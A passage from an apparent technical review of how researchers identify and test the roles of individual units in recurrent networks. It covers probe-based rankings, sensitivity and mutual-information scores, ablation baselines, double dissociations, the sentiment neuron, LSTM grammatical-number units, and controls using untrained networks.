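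Ranking by weight also has a weakness, because the weights depend on each unit's range. A unit that varies between −0.1 and 0.1 needs ten times the weight of one that varies between −1 and 1 to change the probe's output by the same amount, and the penalties discourage large weights. An LSTM unit whose output gate is mostly shut could therefore rank low or high for reasons that have little to do with what it stores. Putting all units on the same scale before training the probe would remove this effect.

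A unit's rank for parts of speech is also a poor guide to how much translation depends on it. Dalvi and colleagues produced a second ranking, which needs no labels. They trained three models on different thirds of the data and scored each unit by its highest correlation with any unit in another model, on the assumption that what several networks learn independently is important. Zeroing the top 50 units in this ranking lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points of BLEU (a 100-point score for overlap with human translations), while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Removing units in order of their part-of-speech rank did less damage than using the label-free order. The label-free ranking scores each unit's importance but does not describe what the unit encodes.

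### Whether the probe or the ranking did the work

Researchers usually judge a ranking by training a probe on its top units and reporting the probe's accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov object that this accuracy also depends on how powerful the probe is, so it can be high for badly chosen units or low for well-chosen ones.

To separate the effect of the ranking from that of the probe, they paired every ranking with every probe. One probe was a linear classifier like that of Dalvi and colleagues. The other modelled each unit's activations as normally distributed for each value of the property, and its ranking was built by repeatedly adding the unit that helped most. They tested each ranking in its original and reversed order, along with a random order, on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in multilingual BERT.

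In almost half of the combinations, every forward ranking did better than the random order and every reversed ranking did worse. In the others, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of units. Sometimes the bell-curve probe did better on random units, or even on a reversed ranking, than the linear probe did on its own best units. In other cases the linear probe had this advantage over the bell-curve probe, because too few units had bell-shaped activations. The linear probe also did better with small sets of units from the bell-curve ranking than with small sets from its own.

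Part of the bell-curve probe's success was memorisation. When Antverg and Belinkov gave each word a random label, with no grammatical pattern to find, this probe learned the labels better than the linear probe did. It was evidently good at recognising individual words, which helps with tags like "determiner" that cover only a few words.

For the LSTM results, comparing the top of a ranking with its bottom is fair if the probe stays the same, and Antverg and Belinkov also found with this comparison that the rankings were generally in the right order. The most often quoted claim that some small number of units "suffices" for a property is weaker, because that number depends on the probe as much as on the network.

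Their own ranking, the comparison of average activations, needs no probe. If $q(z)$ is the average activation vector over all words with value $z$ of an attribute, unit $i$ gets the score

$$r_i = \sum_{z,z'} \lvert q_i(z) - q_i(z') \rvert$$

This ranking takes very little compute, though it still favours units with a large range. To measure how much better it is for changing BERT's predictions, researchers shifted the top units from the average for one gender towards the average for the other and counted how often BERT then predicted the right Spanish word in the wrong gender. In layer 2, this happened for 37% of words when they shifted 50 units from this ranking, compared with 29% for 50 units from the linear ranking and 25% for 80 units from the bell-curve ranking. For English tense in the same layer, the linear ranking did about as well as this one but needed twice as many units. All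 of these results come from transformers, and the same ranking may not do best in an LSTM.

### Sensitivity to the network's own labels

The network's own classifier can also replace the external probe. Xin, Lin and Yu (2019), in *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?*, did this for an LSTM that finds names in news text. Each word gets one of nine labels, which mark it as the beginning (B) or inside (I) of the name of a person, location, organisation or miscellaneous entity, or as outside any name (O). In "Angela Merkel", the first word is B-PER and the second I-PER. The LSTM has a single layer of 50 units that reads left to right, followed by one linear output layer. Its F1 score was 86.4, compared with 89.5 for a stronger model from the same software.

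The output layer gives label $j$ a score by multiplying each unit's activation by a weight $W_{i,j}$ and adding up the products. The contribution of unit $i$ to label $j$ at step $t$ is one of those products, and the sensitivity is the difference between two averages of it:

$$u^{(t)}_{i,j} = W_{i,j}\,h^{(t)}_i$$

$$s_{i,j} = \mathbb{E}\big(u^{(t)}_{i,j} \mid \tilde z^{(t)} = l_j\big) - \mathbb{E}\big(u^{(t)}_{i,j} \mid \tilde z^{(t)} \neq l_j\big)$$

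Here $\tilde z^{(t)}$ is the label that the network predicts. If the weight is 2 and the unit averages 0.6 on words that the network labels B-PER and −0.1 on the rest, the contributions average 1.2 and −0.2, and the sensitivity is 1.4. Because the formula multiplies activation by weight, a unit with a small range and a large weight can score as high as one with a large range and a small weight, and a unit whose activation falls for a label can score as high as one whose activation rises.

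The output is a table of 50 units by nine labels. The values for four units show how different they can be:

| Label | Unit 7 | Unit 10 | Unit 17 | Unit 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-PER | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| I-PER | −0.01 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| B-LOC | 0.02 | 0.06 | 1.17 | 0.52 |
| I-LOC | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 1.71 |
| B-ORG | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| I-ORG | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 1.48 |
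| B-MISC | −0.08 | 1.05 | −0.01 | 0.68 |
| I-MISC | 0.00 | −0.01 | 1.29 | 1.73 |
| O | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.09 | −0.04 |

Three other units are more sensitive to B-MISC than unit 10, even though unit 10 looks like a specialist for that label. Unit 28 ranks first for I-LOC, I-ORG and I-MISC, which suggests that it responds to being inside a name that isn't a person's, a category that no single one of the nine labels covers. If unit 28 raises all three scores by similar amounts, it helps little in choosing among these labels, since only the differences between scores affect the prediction.

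For each label, the units' sensitivities add up exactly to the difference between the label's average score on words that receive it and its average score on words that don't. For B-PER, the 50 sensitivities sum to about 12.2. The top three units contribute 37% of that total and the top ten contribute 73%, so the label depends on a minority of the layer's units, but on far more than one.

Xin and colleagues calculated the rankings on one part of the data and tested them on another. For each of four labels (B-PER, B-MISC, B-LOC and I-ORG), they set units to zero one after another in the order of that label's ranking and tracked accuracy. The targeted label lost accuracy much faster than the others, while accuracy over all words stayed roughly level. Unit 38 ranks seventh for B-LOC and fourth for I-ORG, and zeroing it during the B-LOC test lowered accuracy on both labels.

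They summarise this by saying that dropping an arbitrary unit barely matters overall, whereas dropping specialised units hurts the associated label. This contrast is less clear than it sounds, because most words in news text are not names, so accuracy over all words mainly reflects the O label and would barely change if accuracy on a rare label collapsed. The curves also compare the orders of different labels, and a random order measured on the same label would have been a more direct control. Still, removing units in B-PER's own order hurts B-PER more than other labels, which is what a valid ranking should produce.

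The formula covers only a unit's direct effect on the output at the same step. In a recurrent network, a unit can also affect the output several words later by feeding other units. Unit 7 scores almost nothing on every label, but it could still affect the output in this way. Xin and colleagues leave open what removing such units would do.

They also trained three more networks from different random starting points. The unit numbers changed, but some relations between labels held in all four networks. Units sensitive to the beginning of one kind of name also tended to be sensitive to its continuation, and I-LOC, I-ORG and I-MISC were related in every network. Networks trained on this task may therefore regularly develop a unit like unit 28.

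### Information relays

Both scores above are linear, so they can miss a unit that marks a property with very high or very low values and its absence with middle values. Mutual information is not limited to linear relationships. The entropy $H$ of a variable measures its uncertainty in bits, with 1 bit for a fair yes-or-no question, and mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another.

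Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, used this to find which hidden units carry information from input to output in networks without recurrence. Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025), in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, extended the method to plain RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs.

Divide the hidden units into a set $Y_R$ that might relay the information and the remaining units $Y_0$. Let $X_{\rm in}$ be the true value of a concept, such as whether an object is large or small, and $X_{\rm out}$ the network's answer. The relay information is what $X_{\rm in}$, $X_{\rm out}$ and $Y_R$ all share, given $Y_0$:

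$$I_R = H(X_{\rm in}; X_{\rm out}; Y_R \mid Y_0)$$

This is easier to grasp as a difference of two ordinary quantities:

$$I_R = I(X_{\rm in}; X_{\rm out} \mid Y_0) - I(X_{\rm in}; X_{\rm out} \mid Y_R, Y_0)$$

If the hidden units together determine the answer, the last term is zero, and the relay information is the information that the truth and the answer still share given the states of the excluded units. Excluding a unit that carries no information about the object's size does not change the relay information.

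Relay information scores a set of units, but a ranking needs a score for each unit. Trying every set soon becomes impossible as the number of units grows, so the search is greedy. It starts with all units in $Y_R$, tests excluding each one, permanently excludes the one whose exclusion loses the least information, and repeats until one unit is left. Each unit's score is the total information lost up to and including its own exclusion. Suppose there are four units, and the relay information falls from 1 bit to 1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0 as they are excluded in turn. Their scores are 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 1. Repeating the search for each concept gives the node-by-concept matrix, which has 36 entries for 12 units and three concepts.

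Because the scores accumulate, the last unit always gets the full amount, however widely the network has spread the information. The matrix shows which units come late in the order, but its entries are not shares that add up to a whole.

In a digit classifier with 20 hidden units, Hintze and Adami compared the greedy search with all of the roughly one million possible sets. The search took 30 seconds and the full enumeration took 24 hours, and fewer than 0.9% of sets matched or beat the ones the search found. They also built a control by joining ten small networks, each trained on one digit with two hidden units, so they knew which pair handled each digit. The method found the right pairs. In this control, relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in how much damage a knockout did. In a network trained on all ten digits in the usual way, the lower bound was only 45%, probably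 because the information was spread over more units.

Duplicated information is the method's main weakness. Hintze and Adami warn that when two sets of units hold the same information, the search has no good way to choose between them and may keep either. The formula also assigns nothing to a unit whose perfect copy has been excluded, because knowing that copy already gives the answer. A unit's score can thus depend more on what the search excluded earlier than on what the unit holds. Hintze and Adami expected redundant sets to be uncommon, but many units in their ordinary network relayed information without being essential. *Shannon observables* (2025) suggests that the problem grows with training, because information about the digit in another digit classifier generally became more redundant and depended less on particular neurons.

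Estimating entropies also requires simplifying the activations. Hintze and Adami reduced each unit to two states, roughly "low" and "high", which can discard information. In an example from Hintze and colleagues, a unit could take the values −1, −0.2, 0.2 and 1, with the sign representing an object's brightness and the distance from zero representing its size. Reducing these values to two states would preserve the information about brightness but lose the information about size.

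### Twelve units and three things to remember

The 2025 experiments used networks with 12 recurrent units and a linear layer with three outputs. In the "memory" task, the network receives input from three sensors and later reports whether each was above or below its mean. In the "block" task, it receives camera input as a block moves past and later reports the block's direction, size and brightness. In both tasks, after the informative inputs, the network receives only zeros for a delay period before it has to answer. The delay was either fixed at a value from 1 to 5 steps or varied at random within that range.

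Hintze and colleagues trained 20 networks for each combination of architecture, task and delay, 720 in total. If a network had not reached an accuracy of 0.98 after 2,000 training passes, they replaced it with a new one, so the comparison between architectures includes only networks that had learned their task.

They then checked the rankings with knockouts, setting groups of units to zero just after the last informative input. They began with all 12 units, which should destroy every answer, then knocked out smaller and smaller groups made up of the units most important for one concept. Since units often serve several concepts, they expected the answers for the other two concepts to suffer too, but less. From curves averaged over 20 networks, they concluded that the units the method identifies matter for the function. Like Xin and colleagues, they give no table of losses, so it is hard to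 tell how specific the damage was to the chosen concept.

Hintze and colleagues sorted the matrix entries into "involved" and "not involved" and counted each kind. In all three architectures and both tasks, concepts were spread over several units, and individual units often carried more than one concept. The networks had 12 units and three bits to store, so each concept could have had four units of its own, but training didn't produce that arrangement.

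### When information changes units

Recalculating the matrix at every step showed whether each concept stayed in the same units over time. In a version of the memory task, the three concepts arrived at steps 4, 7 and 10. In the LSTM and the GRU, each concept took about three steps to settle and then mostly stayed in the same units. In the plain RNN, each concept kept moving to different units from one step to the next.

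This is unsurprising given the update rules. An LSTM with its forget gate near 1 keeps each stored value in the same unit, whereas in a plain RNN the recurrent matrix determines where a value goes during the delay. For example, suppose a plain RNN has two units with no bias, and each receives 1.2 times the other's previous activation and nothing from itself. If unit 1 holds 0.66 and unit 2 holds 0, then one step later unit 1 holds 0 and unit 2 holds tanh(1.2 × 0.66), which is again about 0.66. The value keeps alternating between the two units indefinitely, and its sign never changes.

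An output layer that reads unit 2 will answer perfectly after one step but have no information to use after two. Similarly, plain RNNs trained on a single delay can be flawless at that delay and fail one step later. When Hintze and colleagues varied the delay in training, the plain RNNs kept information in place much as the gated networks did. The movement of information between units therefore depends on the training as well as the architecture, and it also depends on the task. In the block task, the average correlation between the matrices at different steps was above 0.8 for all three architectures, so even there the plain RNN's map changed only moderately.

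*Neural Mechanisms of Working Memory Accuracy Revealed by Recurrent Neural Networks* describes the same contrast in single units. Their activity tended to peak at particular moments when delays were fixed, while variable delays could produce activity that stayed high until the response. An event during the delay can also change how a network stores something. In *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity*, Piwek, Stokes and Summerfield (2023) trained plain networks of 200 units to remember two colours at two locations, then gave a cue showing which location mattered. A colour cued at one location stayed in much the same pattern of activity across the units, while a colour cued at the other moved into a different pattern.

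Hintze and colleagues describe the movement of information in plain RNNs as random diffusion and suspect that it contributes to these networks' poor long-range memory. Their suspicion is plausible, but "random" seems wrong. With fixed weights and empty inputs, the network follows the same rule at every step, and these networks were still at least 98% accurate at the delay used in training. The information reaches a place where the output layer can use it at the right moment, and a map could record the route.

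Such a map needs a time index, with an entry for each combination of unit, concept and step. In the two-unit network above, a probe that reads unit 1 at all steps is right whenever the unit holds the value and at chance the rest of the time, for an accuracy of 75%. The same is true of unit 2, so a ranking without the time index would show two mediocre units, even though together they store the value perfectly by alternating. Knockouts would be just as confusing, since zeroing unit 1 erases the memory at one step and does nothing at the next.

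In text, it is probably more useful to count time steps from an event, such as an opening quotation mark, than from the first character of the file. Dalvi and colleagues and Xin and colleagues both averaged over all the positions in their data, which is reasonable for an LSTM if information stays in the same units, as it did in these small tasks. One can check this by ranking the units separately at, say, 1, 5 and 20 steps after the event, and if the three rankings agree, a single ranking is enough.

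## Testing a unit by removing or changing it

Descriptions and rankings come from watching a network run, whereas an ablation changes a unit. Xin and colleagues and Hintze and colleagues both did this by setting highly ranked units to zero. Since the inputs and weights stay the same, the change must have caused any difference in the output.

### What to put in the unit's place

Ablating a unit means replacing its value with another one, because the next computation needs a number. Suppose a language model has a unit whose value is −0.9 after a singular subject and 0 after a plural one, and half of the test sentences have singular subjects. Setting the unit to zero changes nothing in the plural sentences and makes every singular subject look plural. Setting it to its mean, −0.45, makes the subject's grammatical number unclear in both kinds of sentence. Copying in its value from another randomly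 chosen sentence gives the right grammatical number half of the time. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds another option, the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions.

Work on recurrent networks usually replaces a unit's value with zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. The replacement value can change the result a great deal. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a test on transformers that keeps a small set of components and replaces all the others. The original prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacement was zero and in 3% when it was a value from another input.

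In an LSTM, the effect also depends on which value one changes and for how long. Zeroing a unit's hidden activation at a single step leaves its cell state intact, so the stored value is available again at the next step. Zeroing the hidden activation at every step cuts the unit off from the rest of the network. Zeroing the cell state once, in the middle of a quotation, erases what the unit has stored but lets it store something new afterwards, which makes this the most direct test of the claim that the unit stores information about the opening quotation mark.

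Researchers then need to compare the damage with any damage to the network's other abilities, and with the damage from removing other units. For a group of units, the natural control is a random group of equal size. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020), for example, compares removing nine or ten suspected "controller" or "integrator" units from an LSTM with removing the same number of random units from the same layer.

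### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long faced the same problem with brain injuries, and their standard answer is the double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* defines this as a pattern in which one lesion impairs a first function but not a second, and a different lesion impairs the second but not the first. In the textbook case, damage to Broca's area impairs speech production, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

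Here is a made-up example for two units, A and B, in a network that writes text:

| Removed | Closes quotations correctly | Closes brackets correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96% | 90% |
| Unit A | 58% | 89% |
| Unit B | 95% | 55% |
| A random unit (average) | 95% | 89% |

Without unit B, the network loses the ability to close brackets but still closes quotations. This rules out the explanation that removing unit A affects quotations only because closing them is the more fragile ability and any serious damage would affect it first. The last row shows that removing an ordinary unit harms neither ability.

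A double dissociation doesn't prove that the network has two separate mechanisms. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a 1995 model by the psychologist David Plaut that mapped written words to meanings through feed-forward and recurrent connections. Damage to the feed-forward connections mainly hurt performance on abstract words, while damage to the recurrent ones mainly hurt performance on concrete words. The model had no separate module for either kind of word, but concrete words had more semantic features and so made better use of the recurrent connections.

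Chance can also produce a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with a single mechanism whose apparent double dissociations are the two tails of a bell curve. This is a danger when someone removes every unit in turn and reports the most striking pair. Suppose no removal has any true effect, and the measured gap between two abilities varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point. Among 1,300 units, the most extreme would still show gaps of more than three points in each direction. Choosing the units on one half of the data and testing them on the other half avoids the problem.

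Failing to find a double dissociation is also weak evidence. Saha and colleagues found none in tanh networks when they removed units, but they did find one when they removed directions that mix many units.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Its only task was to predict the next byte, which in English text is nearly always the next character. The network was a multiplicative LSTM with a single layer of 4,096 units, and training took about a month.

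Radford and colleagues then ran labelled reviews through the trained network, passed the final cell state for each through tanh, and trained a linear classifier on the results. On sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the classifier reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for the previous best system, an ensemble of 30 models. When labelled examples were scarce, penalizing the absolute values of the weights worked better than penalizing their squares, which suggested that most units were irrelevant to sentiment. They inspected the contributions of individual units and found one that corresponded directly to sentiment.

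On the longer film reviews of the IMDB dataset, the distribution of this unit's final values had two clearly separated peaks, one for positive and one for negative reviews. A simple threshold on the unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for the classifier that used all 4,096 units. Based on this 0.58-point gap, Radford and colleagues suggested that the unit contained almost all the sentiment information the model retained.

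Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value at +1 or −1 at every step while the network was generating text. The network wrote praise at +1, such as a recommendation of some well-fitting trousers, and complaints at −1, though some of the complaints also contained positive sentences. The researchers suggest that this may be because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

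This is good but informal evidence that the unit affects the output. The paper prints random samples but doesn't count how many had the intended sentiment, and it doesn't compare the results with those from fixing other units. Holding the unit at one value through an entire review is also a strong intervention, since its value normally rises and falls with the sentiment of the current passage. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the network's ordinary handling of sentiment depends on that unit.

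### Sufficient but not necessary

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, repeated the classification experiment with the released network and removed the sentiment unit from the classifier's inputs. They used four datasets, namely the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes (MR), customer reviews (CR) and IMDB. For each set of inputs they trained a new classifier, with these accuracies in per cent:

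| Units available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and on SST accuracy rose slightly. On the three datasets of shorter texts, the unit alone was also about three points less accurate than the full set, a larger gap than the one on IMDB that had impressed Radford and colleagues.

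Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers for SST, each on 100 units chosen at random. Most did better than the sentiment unit alone, whose accuracy fell in the lower tail of the distribution. Some other single units were almost as accurate as the sentiment unit. The researchers concluded that other units also carry a meaningful amount of sentiment information.

Both sets of results can be true, because a unit can be sufficient for a task without being necessary for it. Suppose one unit indicates the right sentiment 92% of the time, and each of 100 other units does so only 57% of the time. If the 100 make their errors independently, a majority vote among them is also right about 92% of the time. Accuracy then barely drops whether one deletes the good unit or keeps only that unit. Real units don't make independent errors, but a classifier can weight them better than a vote does.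 It was a mistake to infer from the small gap of 0.58 points that the other units contained little information, because the gap shows only that they add little to what the sentiment unit already provides.

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) found that plain RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs trained directly to classify sentiment all kept a running total of sentiment as a position along one line through the hidden state. This suggests how the information might come to be spread out, because if such a line mixes many units, deleting one of them barely changes the position. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a similar case of what it calls "redundancy" in a different kind of language model, where removing one readable unit had a negligible effect on predictions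 but removing the feature's whole direction did much more damage than removing a random direction.

The critique is also limited, because Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the unit from the classifier's inputs, not from the running network. The sentiment unit was still active and feeding its value to the other 4,095 units at every step, so some of what the classifier found in their activations could have come from it. One could settle this by holding the unit at a neutral value while the network reads a review, then measuring both the network's next-character predictions and what a classifier can recover from the remaining units. Neither paper reports this experiment.

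Donnelly and Roegiest also tested what the final state represents by adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence. The accuracy of the full classifier fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Adding "Terrible" instead lowered it to 72.16%. On the IMDB reviews, which are roughly ten times longer, one extra word made little difference, but ten words lowered accuracy to about 50%. A classifier that used the average state over the whole text was hardly affected. So the final state mostly reflects the sentiment of the last few words, which fits Radford and colleagues' observation that their unit tracked local sentiment through the text. "Sentiment of the current passage" is probably a better label than "sentiment of the review".

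### Two units for grammatical number

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) is the most thorough study of single units in a recurrent language model. It examines how a next-word model keeps track of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", for example, the verb has to agree with "boy", even though the plural noun "cars" is closer. The model, which an earlier group had trained on Wikipedia, has two LSTM layers of 650 units each. It is correct when it gives the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

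Lakretz and colleagues set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and repeated the test with 600 sentences per condition. Only two units, numbers 776 and 988, consistently brought accuracy down to around chance in the difficult conditions. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Example | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | under 10 points lost | under 10 points lost |
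| The boys greet | 100 | under 10 points lost | under 10 points lost |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | under 10 points lost | under 10 points lost |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | under 10 points lost | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | under 10 points lost |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | under 10 points lost |

Plural subjects depend on unit 776 and singular subjects on unit 988, which is a double dissociation. Losses of 33 and 44 points are also far too large to have arisen by chance, even in 1,300 tries.

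The measured effect of removing a unit depended heavily on the test sentences. On a mixed set of sentences from real text, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988, the singular unit, had no comparable effect, so testing only on that set would have missed it.

### How the units store number

After locating the units by ablation, Lakretz and colleagues examined their gates to see how they work. When the subject arrives, the forget gate closes to clear the old content and the input gate opens to let the new value in. The forget gate then stays near 1 and the input gate near 0 until the verb, so the stored value persists and the intervening noun can't overwrite it. The output gate opens just before the verb, when the network uses the value.

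The one departure from this ideal scheme is that the input gate is not fully shut on the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues guess that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the grammatical number.

Unit 988 stores a singular subject as a negative value, and its output weights to singular verb forms are also negative, so their product raises the scores of those forms. For instance, with an activation of −0.8 and a weight of −0.5 to "greets", the unit adds 0.4 to the score of "greets". For both number units, the weights to singular verbs and the weights to plural verbs form two separate groups, unlike those of two arbitrary units that Lakretz and colleagues checked.

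Each of the two units mainly signals one grammatical number, either singular or plural. As in the made-up example above, setting one of these units to zero removes the signal for its number and changes little for the other. The neat split between singular and plural is therefore partly due to using zero as the replacement value. With the mean instead, removing either unit might have hurt performance on both kinds of sentence.

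The network still handled simple sentences with either unit removed, so it must also represent number somewhere else. To find out where, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear model to read the subject's number from the cell states of all the other units at the moment the subject appears, then applied it to later words. The model worked for several words but became reliably wrong at the second noun, because the other units had switched to the number of "cars". Ten of these short-range units had output weights that separated singular from plural verbs, as the two long-range units did. Removing all ten hurt performance on the simple sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten.

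The long-range units also need a signal for when to hold their value and when to release it. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units whose activity shows how deeply nested a word is in the sentence's grammatical structure, and found a small set of such "syntax units". The activity of one of them, unit 1150, rises from the subject to the verb and drops sharply afterwards, even when another verb comes in between. Its weights into the forget gates of units 776 and 988 are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights into their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below. While unit 1150 is positive, it therefore pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which protects the stored number.

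The evidence for unit 1150 is somewhat weaker than the evidence for the number units. Removing the whole set of syntax units hurt agreement across an intervening noun more than removing random sets did, but one of the five comparisons was only marginally significant. Unit 1150 was also not one of the units whose removal alone consistently reduced accuracy to chance. Perhaps other units can partly replace it, in which case the connection seen in the weights is real but not indispensable.

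Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, repeated the analysis on 20 Italian networks that differed only in their random starting points. They ranked the units by how much damage removing each one alone did, then removed the top one, the top two, the top three and so on. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, every network's accuracy fell to chance after the removal of fewer than four of its 1,300 units. Removing more units pushed accuracy below chance, so the damaged networks had a bias towards the singular.

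In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit showed the same pattern of gates as in English. This makes the mechanism much more believable than if it had been found in only one training run. In seven of them, that unit was two-sided, taking negative values for one grammatical number and positive values for the other. Removing a two-sided unit could hurt both singular and plural sentences, so it wouldn't produce a double dissociation between them, even though the storage is just as local. The Italian networks also had units for grammatical gender, and removing three units reduced accuracy on gender agreement to near chance.

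The unit-level account also predicts that the network should struggle to carry two numbers at once, because only a few units can carry number past an intervening noun. The network must do this in "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers", where the long-range units are already holding the number of "boys" when "father" arrives. As predicted, in sentences of this kind the network handled the outer verb ("know") but fell below chance on the inner one ("watches"). People also made more errors on the inner verb but stayed above chance.

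### Selective units that matter no more than others

The number units are both highly specific and important, and it would be natural to assume that these properties go together. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in image classifiers. For each unit they found the class with the highest average activation, $\mu_{\max}$, and the average activation over all other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$, and calculated

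$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

A unit that averages 0.8 on dogs and 0.2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.6. Morcos and colleagues removed each unit and measured how much the network's error on test images increased. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the increase in error was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for small photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Using mutual information instead of selectivity gave similar results.

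They also found that when units were removed, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy faster than networks that had learned real ones. Among 200 networks trained on the same photographs, the five that generalised best withstood losing units better than the five that generalised worst. Heavy dependence on individual units can therefore be a sign of poor learning in image networks.

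This work tested a feed-forward network, a convolutional network and a 50-layer residual network, but no recurrent network. All three used ReLU units, for which zero means "silent". The damage was also averaged over all classes, which can hide a unit's importance. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) shows that removing a unit from an image network can substantially harm a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. Similarly, the importance of the language model's singular unit did not show up in the mixed sentences.

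Redundancy can also hide a unit's role, and *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that reliance on single-unit ablation could explain why studies of selectivity disagree. Morcos and colleagues' result is best taken as a warning that a unit's selectivity is weak evidence of its importance until someone has removed the unit and tested the specific ability it is supposed to serve.

### Comparing with an untrained network

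All of these tests assume that the network learned whatever its units encode. But even a recurrent network with random weights carries information about its past inputs, and a trained output layer can often use that information well.

In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) fed pre-trained word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers, into LSTMs with random weights and trained only a linear classifier on the result. On film-review sentiment, the random LSTM reached 77.2%, compared with 79.7% for InferSent, a trained LSTM encoder that used the same kind of word vectors. Over ten tasks, the best random method trailed the trained encoder by 1.7 points on average. The gap is small partly because the word vectors already contain much of the relevant information. Mixing them at random into a 4,096-dimensional state also makes it easier for a linear classifier to separate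 the classes.

*On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing* (Ding and Larson, 2021) applied the same idea to a task where the order of events should matter more. Knowledge tracing uses a student's past answers to predict which questions they will get right. Ding and Larson compared a fully trained LSTM with one in which they trained only the final linear layer and left the recurrent layer at its random starting weights. They scored both by AUC, the chance that a correctly answered question gets a higher prediction than an incorrectly answered one. On one version of a widely used dataset, the fully trained LSTM scored 0.82 and the other 0.79, while two older statistical models scored 0.73 and 0.63. The gap between the two LSTMs was just as small on the other datasets.

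Ding and Larson's conclusion that the network does not properly learn the recurrent relations goes a bit far. Full training helped on every dataset, and the difference was larger when measured by the squared correlation between predictions and answers (0.31 against 0.26). The two networks might also reach similar scores in different ways. But the result shows that good predictions don't prove that the recurrent layer has learned much. The trained network's accuracy would be weak support for labelling its units by skill, because a network whose recurrent layer had learned nothing about skills was nearly as accurate.

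Intervention results still need to be compared with results from a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of such networks. If an output layer is trained to rely on a random-weight unit that happens to carry some information, zeroing that unit will hurt the output, and a search through hundreds of units will find the ones where the damage looks specific.

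Any map of what a network has learned therefore needs an untrained network as a control. Researchers keep the architecture and the input vectors, draw new random recurrent weights, train only the output layer or the probe, and repeat the entire procedure, including the search for the best units. Several random draws show how well the best unit can score by luck. Labels that score about as well in these networks describe what the inputs and the architecture provide, and only the part of a score above that level can count as learned. Neither sentiment paper includes this control, so it is unknown how well 100 random units from an untrained network would classify the same reviews.

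The evidence for the number units is stronger, because part of it comes from the weights themselves. Weights drawn uniformly from a fixed range, as in Wieting and Kiela's random LSTMs, are never more than about 1.7 standard deviations from their mean. The weights from unit 1150 into the gates of the number units are between 7 and 16 standard deviations from the mean, so training must have produced them.

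## Weight-threshold graphs of the connections between neurons

To make a weight-threshold graph, researchers take all the weights between the units of a trained network, keep only the strongest, and draw them as arrows, hoping that well-connected units, loops or groups will stand out. Lakretz and colleagues instead identified the units that mattered first, then looked up particular weights to find out how unit 1150 affects the number units.

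The weights stay fixed after training, so drawing the graph requires no data or labels, but the graph also does not show how active the units are. A strong weight from a unit that always stays near zero has almost no effect, yet its arrow is as thick as that of any equally strong weight.

### Drawing the graph

1. Choose a matrix. A GRU has three recurrent matrices and an LSTM four, and an arrow means something different in each. In an LSTM's candidate matrix, an arrow from unit A to unit B means that A affects what B stores. In the forget-gate matrix, it means that A affects how long B keeps it. Combining the matrices can hide this. Unit 1150 pushes the number units' forget gates up and their input gates down, but a sum of absolute weights would show only that the units have strong connections.
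2. Check the direction. Here $R_{jk}$ is the weight from unit $k$ to unit $j$, but some software stores the matrix the other way round, and reading it wrongly reverses every arrow.
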